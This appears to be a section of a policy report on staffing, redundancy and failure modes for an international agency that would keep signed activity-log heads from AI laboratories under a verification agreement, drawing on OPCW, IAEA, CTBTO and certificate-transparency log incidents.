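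### Seven years and out

Professional staff at the OPCW may normally serve no more than seven years in total, under staff regulations that its members adopted in July 1999 (OPCW, 2022). In their decisions, the members describe the OPCW as a "non-career organisation" without explaining why. The likely reasons are that turnover gives more countries a chance to place their nationals, brings in people with recent experience of industry, and stops officials from becoming entrenched.

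The members have been making exceptions almost ever since:

- The OPCW (2003) set the average turnover of staff under the limit at one-seventh a year, but let the Director-General keep some people longer if losing them would harm the organisation's finances or operations.
- In 2011, after an earlier amendment in 2006, the OPCW extended that power until April 2016 for verification and inspection work, as a "one-time measure".
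- In 2022 the members took a decision on rehiring former inspectors. Under OPCW's *Inspector (P-4) Rehire*, an inspector has to leave first and can then return for three years at most.
- The OPCW (2023) allowed one-year extensions in exceptional circumstances, up to three years past the limit.
- The OPCW (2025) allowed rehiring on an exceptional basis and stressed the importance of experienced staff.

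An organisation that rewrites a rule this often is probably losing people it needs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the limit already causes a brain drain, though they give no figures. If one-seventh of its inspectors left each year, an agency with 75 would lose about 11 annually. If new inspectors needed a year of training before leading a visit, one in seven would be in training at any time.

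The IAEA has a similar rotation policy, which normally limits professional staff to about seven years, though some people get longer contracts. In the two years to June 2025, 249 of its regular professional staff left, or nearly 11% a year, compared with the OPCW's target of 14%. The IAEA expected 360 of the remaining 1,136 to leave within the next seven years, 277 because they would reach retirement age and 83 because they already held a final contract.

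A fixed limit could also weaken inspectors' independence. An inspector whose job ends after seven years has to think about the next one, which may be with their own government or, in an AI agency, with one of the laboratories it inspects.

Short terms suit the staff who read log entries, while long terms suit those who guard keys and archives. AI changes so quickly that Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect inspection methods to need revision every six to 24 months. A machine-learning engineer who had been away from the laboratories for seven years would be about four to 14 revisions behind. But if a dispute in 2047 depended on a head received in 2027, an agency with a seven-year limit would have replaced its staff almost three times, and nobody who had handled that head would still be there. Written records and signed receipts would help, but so would an archivist who remembered that a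 server was faulty in 2027.

### Borrowed people

Governments already lend the agencies staff. In the two years to June 2025, 16 member states had arrangements to pay for junior professional officers at the IAEA, and funded 57. Both Vienna agencies also use experts whose governments pay their salaries. At a minimal custodian, junior officers could share the night shifts, as long as none could use the signing key alone. Lent experts may have divided loyalties, so the agency would have to be more careful about letting them read entries.

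AI laboratories could lend people who understand training runs better than any government employee. But an engineer who had spent a year reading a competitor's entries would take that knowledge back to their employer. It would be safer for engineers from several laboratories to work together on the entry format and search software without ever seeing a real log. The agency could also hire people who have left a laboratory for good and keep them away from their former employer's logs for a few years, although those are the logs they would understand best.

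### Contractors

The CTBTO committed $96.0 million to goods and services in 2025, and a contractor runs the network that carries its data. A custodian could also buy network links, building maintenance and much of its software. The IAEA had 280 consultants on 1 June 2025, each hired for a limited time to do a specific task. It has tightened their contracts to deal with conflicts of interest. Such conflicts would be a bigger problem in AI, because many consultants with the right knowledge also advise the laboratories.

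Contractors suit work that somebody else can check afterwards, such as a server the agency can test or a program a second company can review. But a contractor given the signing key could copy it and sign false receipts for years before anyone noticed.

### National institutes

Several governments have AI security institutes that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Their staff probably include some of the few public employees who could judge whether a training record makes sense. Hiring those people away would weaken the institutes, so it would make more sense for the agency to share their work.

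The IAEA could serve as a model. Its regular budget pays for inspections, but it relies increasingly on national support programmes for new instruments and methods. Twenty-three countries, including the United States, China and Russia, run such programmes, as does the European Commission. Rivals therefore contribute to the same department even while they disagree about its findings.

AI institutes could do similar work without seeing any laboratory's secrets. They could test power meters, develop ways to detect a disguised training run, or teach the agency's analysts what a normal log looks like. Having them examine real entries would be riskier, because an institute might be reluctant to find fault with a company from its own country, and a laboratory might refuse to show its entries to a foreign institute.

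### Tools that outsiders can check

Open software would save the minimal custodian the most work. If members repeat every consistency check with their own copies of the program, the agency doesn't need a large team to look for its own mistakes.

The CTBTO already gives its members' national data centres a package of analysis programs called "NDC in a box", which it updated in February 2025. It is also moving its radionuclide programs to open-source software that both its staff in Vienna and the national centres can use. The American data centre, in turn, contributed a new program for analysts, and 25 national centres tried it and sent comments before the trial ended in July 2025.

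Open tools help less with reading entries, because outsiders can't repeat an analyst's work on a secret log, but outsiders could test the analyst. The CTBTO gives its radionuclide laboratories a proficiency test each year. An AI agency could ask the national institutes to write artificial logs, some with a forbidden training run hidden among thousands of ordinary jobs, and mix them into its analysts' normal work. The members could then compare the share of hidden runs the analysts found with what the agency spends on salaries. If the analysts found only two of ten, for example, the members could stop paying for the verifying job and keep the minimal one.

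## Would a single custodian be a single point of failure?

An agency that only kept log heads would be small, with perhaps 24 people, a few servers and one signing key. A fire, a break-in or a budget dispute could disable the whole agency. The custodian could lose its records, stop answering, or sign a false or second version of a log, and each would damage an AI agreement in a different way.

### What each failure would cost

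Suppose the agency has collected heads for five years and then loses them all. The laboratories still have their logs and keep sending new heads, but the agency has nothing to compare these with. It has to accept them on trust, as a witness does with the first head of a new log. A laboratory that wanted to rewrite the past five years of its log could do so that week. Honest laboratories could produce old heads that carry the agency's signature, but a dishonest one could claim to have lost its copies too. The loss would affect every monitored country at once, whereas the gap in Iran's nuclear record affects only one.

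An outage at the agency would do limited harm because each laboratory's earlier record would stay fixed. If the agency were offline for a day, a laboratory would have a day instead of a minute to invent entries before submitting a head. Longer outages would do more harm, as would outages that a government could foresee, such as planned weekend maintenance, because it could prepare to falsify the record. If the agreement also required laboratories to stop training whenever the agency could not accept their heads, a single server failure would halt training at every laboratory under the agreement, and members would probably drop the rule after the first such day.

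The custodian could replace a head in its files with a false one only with the laboratory's help or a stolen copy of the laboratory's key. It could then put the old date on the new head, and members would go on relying on the record because they would have no sign that it had changed. If they found out later, they would have reason to doubt everything the custodian had ever signed, including heads used to clear innocent laboratories. This failure is the least likely, but it is the only one that members might never notice.

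### How certificate logs have broken

Certificate logs on the web offer the longest record of small teams making promises about data and breaking them. They are logs and not custodians, so the comparison is loose. Sorted by the same types of failure, Ayer's count of 23 incidents looks like this:

| What went wrong | Incidents | Incidents that ended the log |
|---|---|---|
| The log lost data, or issued a receipt for a certificate and never published it | 7 | 7 |
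| The log published certificates late, or was down for days | 10 | 3 |
| The log contradicted itself, held a wrong entry, or may have lost its signing key | 6 | 6 |

Most logs survived being late or silent. None survived losing records or contradicting itself.

Ayer blames six of the 23 incidents, and probably four more, on software that accepted certificates faster than it could add them to the tree. He traces another six to unsuitable databases. He thinks sturdier software would have prevented between 12 and 18 of the 23.

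Sectigo's Mammoth 2024 H1 log is a typical example of a log failure. On 9 January 2024 Chrome's monitoring found certificates that the log had issued receipts for but had not published in time, including two that were missing altogether. Sectigo found that a shortage of disk space had corrupted the database (Ibarra Lopez, 2024, *Announcing the retirement of Sectigo Mammoth 2024 H1 Log*). Two days later it reported that it could not recover, and Chrome retired the log at the end of the month. Matt Palmer replied to the announcement that other certificates might be missing too and that nobody could know how many.

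The one security compromise on Ayer's list happened on 2 May 2020, when intruders used a newly published flaw to enter the system that managed a DigiCert log's servers. *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability* (Rowley, 2020) reports that DigiCert doubted the intruders had taken the signing key but could not rule it out. The next day, DigiCert told the public to assume they had taken it and named the last head it still trusted. DigiCert's other logs ran on separate systems and kept running.

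None of the log failures up to 2021 affected people browsing the web, according to *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021). Browsers required each certificate to carry receipts from several logs, and at least one of those logs had to still be in good standing. A certificate valid for 180 days needed two receipts, and one valid for three years needed five, because a log is more likely to fail over a longer period.

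The same reasoning applies to log heads, which may have to last for decades. If a custodian has a 2% chance each year of permanently losing its archive, it has a 33% chance of losing it within 20 years. If three custodians each hold a copy and fail independently, the chance that all three lose theirs in that time is about 4%, and with five it is about 0.4%. The 2% is a guess, but the gap between one copy and several would be large for any plausible figure.

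Extra copies of a log head help only with damage that happens after the log signs it. The flipped bit that ruined DigiCert's Yeti2022 log got into the tree before the log signed the head, so every copy of that head was wrong.

Chrome's response to the stolen key also suggests a rule for custodians. *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* (O'Brien, 2020) explains that Chrome cannot distinguish accidents from deliberate misbehaviour, so it treats nearly every incident as deliberate. An AI agreement could likewise suspend a custodian that might have lost its key without deciding who was to blame, which would make it easier to suspend a respected institution. Chrome still let the log's old receipts count towards the required number, because rejecting them would have broken millions of certificates. It could do so because each of those certificates also had a receipt from another log. If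 someone stole a lone custodian's key, they could sign a false head with any past date, and there would be no other receipt to check it against.

### Break-ins at the OPCW and the UN

International organisations attract better-equipped intruders than certificate logs do. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted* describes how Dutch military intelligence, with British help, stopped a Russian operation against the OPCW on 13 April 2018. Four Russian military intelligence officers, who had entered the country on diplomatic passports, had parked a hired car beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague with equipment in the boot for hacking its networks. The Dutch escorted them out of the country. According to ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018), the Dutch government made the case public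 in October because exposure would hamper the officers' work elsewhere.

OPCW (2018) thanked the Netherlands and said it had noticed more hostile activity on its networks since early that year and had told its members. The host country caught the men in the car park, which a custodian with 24 staff could not have done. The agency's host government could try to read its files, as SWIFT's experience shows, but the agency would also depend on that government to keep other countries' spies away.

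Intruders broke into UN offices in Geneva and Vienna from July 2019 and reached dozens of servers. Accounts of the damage conflict. Swissinfo quotes a spokesman for the UN human rights office, which was affected, as saying that the intruders "did not get very far" and took nothing confidential. Another UN spokesman called the incident serious and said that it had compromised "core infrastructure components". MobileSyrup (2020) reports an allegation that the intruders took around 400 GB of data.

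The UN told neither the public nor its own staff about the break-in, according to GIJN. It confirmed the attack on 29 January 2020, after the news agency The New Humanitarian obtained an internal report (RFE/RL, *UN Confirms Cyberattack At Geneva, Vienna Offices In 2019*, 2020). The UN said it had kept quiet because it could not establish the nature and scope of the incident. A former US government hacker told the Associated Press that the intruders had deleted logs to hide their traces, which may partly explain why the UN could not establish what had happened.

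A custodian should treat itself as one more monitored site. It could keep an activity log of its own servers, send the heads to several members every minute, and store a copy of the entries where its administrators cannot delete them. If intruders deleted entries from the log, the heads would reveal the deletion and the copy would show what they had removed.

Keeping a break-in secret would be the greater danger. If a custodian had hidden the presence of intruders from July to January, members would have spent half a year relying on signatures from a machine that somebody else might control. Other organisations have disclosed break-ins sooner. DigiCert announced its own within a day, and the Red Cross published an account of a 2022 attack on servers holding data about more than 515,000 people (ICRC 2022). An agreement should require the custodian to report a suspected break-in within a fixed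 time, such as 24 hours, even if it doesn't yet know what happened.

### How many signatures to require

If several custodians check each head, members can refuse to accept a head until *k* of the *n* custodians have signed it. Two conflicting heads need 2*k* signatures in all, so at least 2*k* − *n* custodians must sign both, which an honest custodian with working software never does. If 2*k* − *n* is zero or less, the laboratory can get both heads signed without any dishonest custodian. Raising *k* makes the system more vulnerable to outages, because members can't accept any head once *n* − *k* + 1 custodians are down.

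If there are five custodians, A to E, and a rule requires three signatures, a dishonest laboratory needs only one dishonest custodian to get two conflicting logs signed. The laboratory shows its true log to A, B and C, and a rewritten one to C, D and E. A, B, D and E sign in good faith because each sees a log that only grows, but C has to sign both versions. If the rule required four signatures, each version would need four of the five custodians, so at least three would have to sign both.

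The table's last column assumes that each custodian is unavailable 3.4% of the time, as the CTBTO's links were in 2025, and that outages are independent.

| Rule | Dishonest signers needed for two accepted versions | Outages that stop the system | Expected time stopped in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 1 | 1 | 12 days |
| Two of five | 0 | 4 | 3 minutes |
| Three of five | 1 | 3 | 3 hours |
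| Four of five | 3 | 2 | 4 days |
| Five of seven | 3 | 3 | 11 hours |

Requiring signatures from three of five custodians is no harder to cheat than relying on one, since a single dishonest signer is enough in either case. It may even be easier, because the laboratory has five signers it could try to corrupt. But cheating would leave more evidence. C could sign one head with A and B and a conflicting head with D and E, but if B and D ever compared heads, C's signatures on both would expose it. A lone custodian that has replaced a head may leave nobody with the original.

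With a fixed number of custodians, requiring one more signature raises the number of dishonest signers needed to get two conflicting heads accepted by two, and lowers the number of outages needed to block a head by one. For log heads, requiring four of five signatures is probably better than three of five, because a head that misses its quorum one day can collect its signatures the next, whereas members may never discover a forgery that was accepted. If the agreement makes laboratories switch off their chips when they can't get a head accepted, four idle days a year would be expensive, and requiring five signatures from seven custodians would be worth the extra trouble.

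A high quorum also lets a small group block the system. If the American and Chinese governments each ran one of five custodians and the rule required four signatures, they could together stop the system by refusing to sign.

A low quorum can still be safe if the people who rely on the heads check more signatures than the quorum requires. Valsorda gives the example of a rule that accepts signatures from any three of ten witnesses. Two conflicting versions of the log could easily collect three signatures each, so he says that whoever monitors the log must periodically see signatures from at least eight of the ten. Any group of eight shares at least one member with any group of three, and an honest witness in both groups would have refused to sign one of the versions. An AI agreement could require only three signatures to accept a head at first and have the agency collect the rest within a day.

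The arithmetic assumes that a laboratory controls none of the custodians. If its home government runs one of them, requiring three of five signatures may give no protection, because that custodian could be the one dishonest signer needed. Valsorda's own keyserver, built to demonstrate such a log, has this weakness. It needs signatures from two of three witnesses, and one of the three belongs to Geomys, the organisation that runs the keyserver. By the formula, Geomys could show two versions of the log without anyone else's help. Mih's rule that a producer's own witness doesn't count would close this gap. For AI logs, the agreement could exclude the custodian from the laboratory's own country and require three of the other four signatures. It would then take two dishonest signers to defeat the scheme and two outages to halt it.

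### Custodians that fail together

The number of custodians is misleading if one event can affect several of them. The ArmoredWitness network had 15 devices, held by trusted people in different places. But Transparency.dev, which describes the project on behalf of its builders, names one "reputational unit" behind the network, Google's TrustFabric team. All the devices run that team's software, so a bad update could affect all of them, even though a threshold of ten signatures out of 15 would appear to require five dishonest signers to defeat. Spreading out the devices helps against theft or pressure on one holder, and the team publishes its designs and records each software update in a public log, so a bad update would leave a trace. But in the formula, the network is closer to one custodian than to 15.

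Valsorda's policy format counts operators rather than machines. A rule can require three of ten operators and let each use any one of its machines, so an operator with 15 devices gains reliability but no extra votes. The software must also count correctly. Docker's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a program that users could set to require signatures from several logs. It counted the signatures without checking that they came from different logs, so one compromised log could satisfy the rule alone.

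Shared software has already caused failures. *Retire halloumi2026h2* (van Pelt, 2025) reports that IPng Networks closed a certificate log on 8 September 2025 because a bug in TesseraCT, a program written at Google, had put wrong data into two entries. The operator had made no mistake that other operators would have avoided. In December, *Maintenance on IPng's Halloumi and Lipase logs* (van Pelt, 2025) reported a less serious fault in TesseraCT that affected every type of log the program could run. IPng also runs logs on a different program, Sunlight, and IPng's archive lists only the TesseraCT log as retired because of a bug.

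Running logs on different software is not enough to keep them from failing together if the same people operate them. DigiCert lost three logs in March 2025, one running its own software and two running Google's. Blevins (2025), in *DigiCert working to address log issues*, attributed all three losses to the company sizing its databases on the previous year's logs when new entries were arriving at more than twice the earlier rate.

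Suppose five custodians each have the 2% yearly chance of losing their archives assumed above, and all run the same program. If a fault in that program also has a 1% yearly chance of destroying every copy, the chance of losing everything in 20 years rises from 0.4% to about 19%. Adding a sixth custodian with the same program would hardly change that figure. Moving one of the five to a program without such a fault would reduce the chance to about 6%. The remaining risk is mostly that the fault destroys the other four copies and the fifth custodian loses its archive separately.

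Money and governments can link custodians in the same way. Suppose a rule requires four of five signatures, and one government funds three of the custodians, all research institutes. A forger needs three dishonest signers, and that government might secure all three with a single request. If two of the five rent servers from the same cloud company, a single outage there would stop the system. Members should therefore ask how few separate decisions or accidents could cause the number of failures in the table. They could agree to publish each custodian's software, funder, host country and cloud supplier, and to limit how many custodians may share any one of them.

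### Four arrangements

The table shows which failures each arrangement would survive.

| Arrangement | Lost records | Silence | A false or second version | Dissolution of the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency alone | No | No | No | No |
| The agency with backup sites | Yes, if no fault or intruder can reach every site | Technical faults only | No | Only if somebody takes over a site |
| The agency as one signer among states and private witnesses | Only if the others keep every head | Yes, within the limits of the quorum | Yes, if enough signers are independent | New heads yes, old ones only if the others kept them |
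| The agency as archive, with a full copy of the heads held by every party | Yes | Old heads yes, new ones only if laboratories can send them to members directly | Members can detect it by comparing copies | Yes |

Backup sites would have saved a custodian from the disk failure that ended Mammoth 2024 H1, provided that one of them was out of the main system's reach. A backup that copies every change within seconds also copies every deletion, so at least one site should accept new heads but never alter old ones. Restoring a backup onto faulty equipment may not help. *Elephant2026h1 index corruption and repair* (Stradling, 2026) reports that Sectigo rebuilt the damaged index of another log in 2026, and that the new index soon showed signs of corruption. The main weakness is that every site belongs to the same agency. A Director-General who wanted to replace a head could order the change at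 all of them, and a government that cut off the agency's money would close them all.

The arrangement with several signers is the strongest against a dishonest agency, because no single institution's signature is enough. But if the agency lost its files and the other signers had kept only the latest heads, as witnesses may, they could confirm that the logs had not changed since yesterday but would have no heads from five years ago. To prevent this, the agreement would have to require every signer to keep all the heads.

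Each head should also go to every signer, not just to those a laboratory chooses. Gable (2023), in *"at least one SCT from non-Retired log" requirement*, considers website certificates that each carry receipts from two of eight logs, picked at random. There are 28 possible pairs, so if two logs fail, about one certificate in 28 depends on those two. Similarly, if 100 laboratories each chose two of eight custodians at random, two failures would leave about three or four laboratories without a working custodian. A laboratory planning to cheat might also choose the two weakest custodians.

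Giving every member a full copy is the best protection for old records. Fifty copies would cost almost nothing to keep, and an intruder would have to alter all of them. But the copies all come through the agency, which could work with a laboratory to send one version to half the members and another to the rest. Members would notice only if they compared their copies, which a program could do once an hour by exchanging hashes of the files.

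If members held only a hash of each head, to hide how fast the logs were growing, they could detect a replaced head but not restore a lost one. The laboratory could supply its own copy for members to check against the hash, but a laboratory with something to hide would have no reason to help. Encrypted copies would let members restore lost heads, as long as the key was not lost with the agency.

An agreement can combine the last two arrangements. The agency, a few governments and one or two private witnesses would sign each head, and every member would keep a copy. The additional signers would bear most of the extra cost, which would be modest because the checking is automatic and not all of them would need duty officers.

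### Who answers for a missing head

A diplomat might object that seven custodians are worse than one because each can assume that another will deal with a problem. If a laboratory's log head arrives with four signatures and the rule requires five, the laboratory can blame the custodians, and the custodians can blame one another or the network. If each of the seven were unavailable 3.4% of the time, at least one signature would be missing about a fifth of the time, so there would be many occasions for dispute.

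The objection is fair, but responsibility can also be unclear within a single body. In March 2025 DigiCert's monitoring sent alerts for days that one of its logs was failing, and nobody acted on them until 31 March. Blevins attributes this partly to a "lack of clear ownership" inside the company. The team that received the alerts was not familiar with the log software, and the alerts didn't explain what to do.

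Chrome's Certificate Transparency (CT) programme shows that one body can oversee many log holders. Various companies and volunteers run the logs, and Chrome's security engineers watch all of them with the same monitoring program. Chrome expects the logs to be available 99% of the time and always correct, and expects operators to report incidents and maintenance (Acer 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*). At 96.6% availability, the CTBTO's links would have missed Chrome's standard in 2025. Chrome's engineers take turns on duty and aim to respond within 24 hours. Chrome also announced clearer rules on how operators should detect and handle incidents (DeBlasio 2025, *Update to Chrome's CT Log Policy*).

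An AI agreement could give the agency the same role. Every custodian would store and sign heads, but only the agency would contact a laboratory about a gap, and it would have to do so within the hour. A custodian that refused to sign would have to give a written reason, such as a failed consistency proof or a log size that didn't match its records. Members would then know whom to ask about a gap or a refusal.

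This makes the agency a single point of failure again, at least for follow-up. Chrome has the same weakness, since its engineers decide which logs the browser trusts. But if the agency failed to follow up on a gap, the other custodians would still have the evidence, and the agreement could let any of them raise it with the members after, say, three days.

### If the agency is dissolved

Members might close the agency because they had replaced it, they had stopped funding it, or the agreement had collapsed. Its archive would matter most after a collapse, when governments would be accusing each other of past breaches and would be least likely to agree on who should keep the files. The files might also lose their legal protection when the agency that owned them closed.

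Operators of certificate logs regularly close old ones, and what happens to the contents depends largely on goodwill. Sectigo shut down its original Mammoth log in May 2023 and referred users to Google's copy (Colon, 2023, *Shutting Down Mammoth CT Log*). Let's Encrypt also directs readers to Google's copy of one of its logs, but warns that Google has not promised to keep it running (*Shutting down Sapling 2023h2 and Oak 2023*, 2024). This is tolerable for expired certificates but would not be for records that a government might need in 20 years. Private witnesses also make short commitments. IPng Networks supports its witnesses until December 2029 and renews the commitment each year.

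Valsorda's *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* describes a better way to close a log. In January 2026 he released the log's archive as a torrent, which lets anyone who downloads a copy share it with others. But after the log had gone offline, Ayer pointed out that Chrome still listed it as usable. An AI agency that switched off its servers before members had formally ended its duties would create the same confusion, and some governments might treat the missing receipts as a breach by the laboratories.

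The treaty should therefore specify what happens to the records if the agency closes. Before closing, the agency could combine every head it had received into one Merkle tree and give each member the root hash. At 52.6 million heads a year, the tree would hold about 1.05 billion heads after 20 years, and the inclusion proof for any one of them would need only 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. Any member that kept the 32-byte root could detect changes made by whoever inherited the archive. The inheritor could still lose the archive or refuse to open it, so several members should hold complete copies by then.

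The agency would also have to destroy its signing key in front of witnesses from several countries. Otherwise a former employee with a copy could produce receipts for heads the agency never received, backdated to before it closed.
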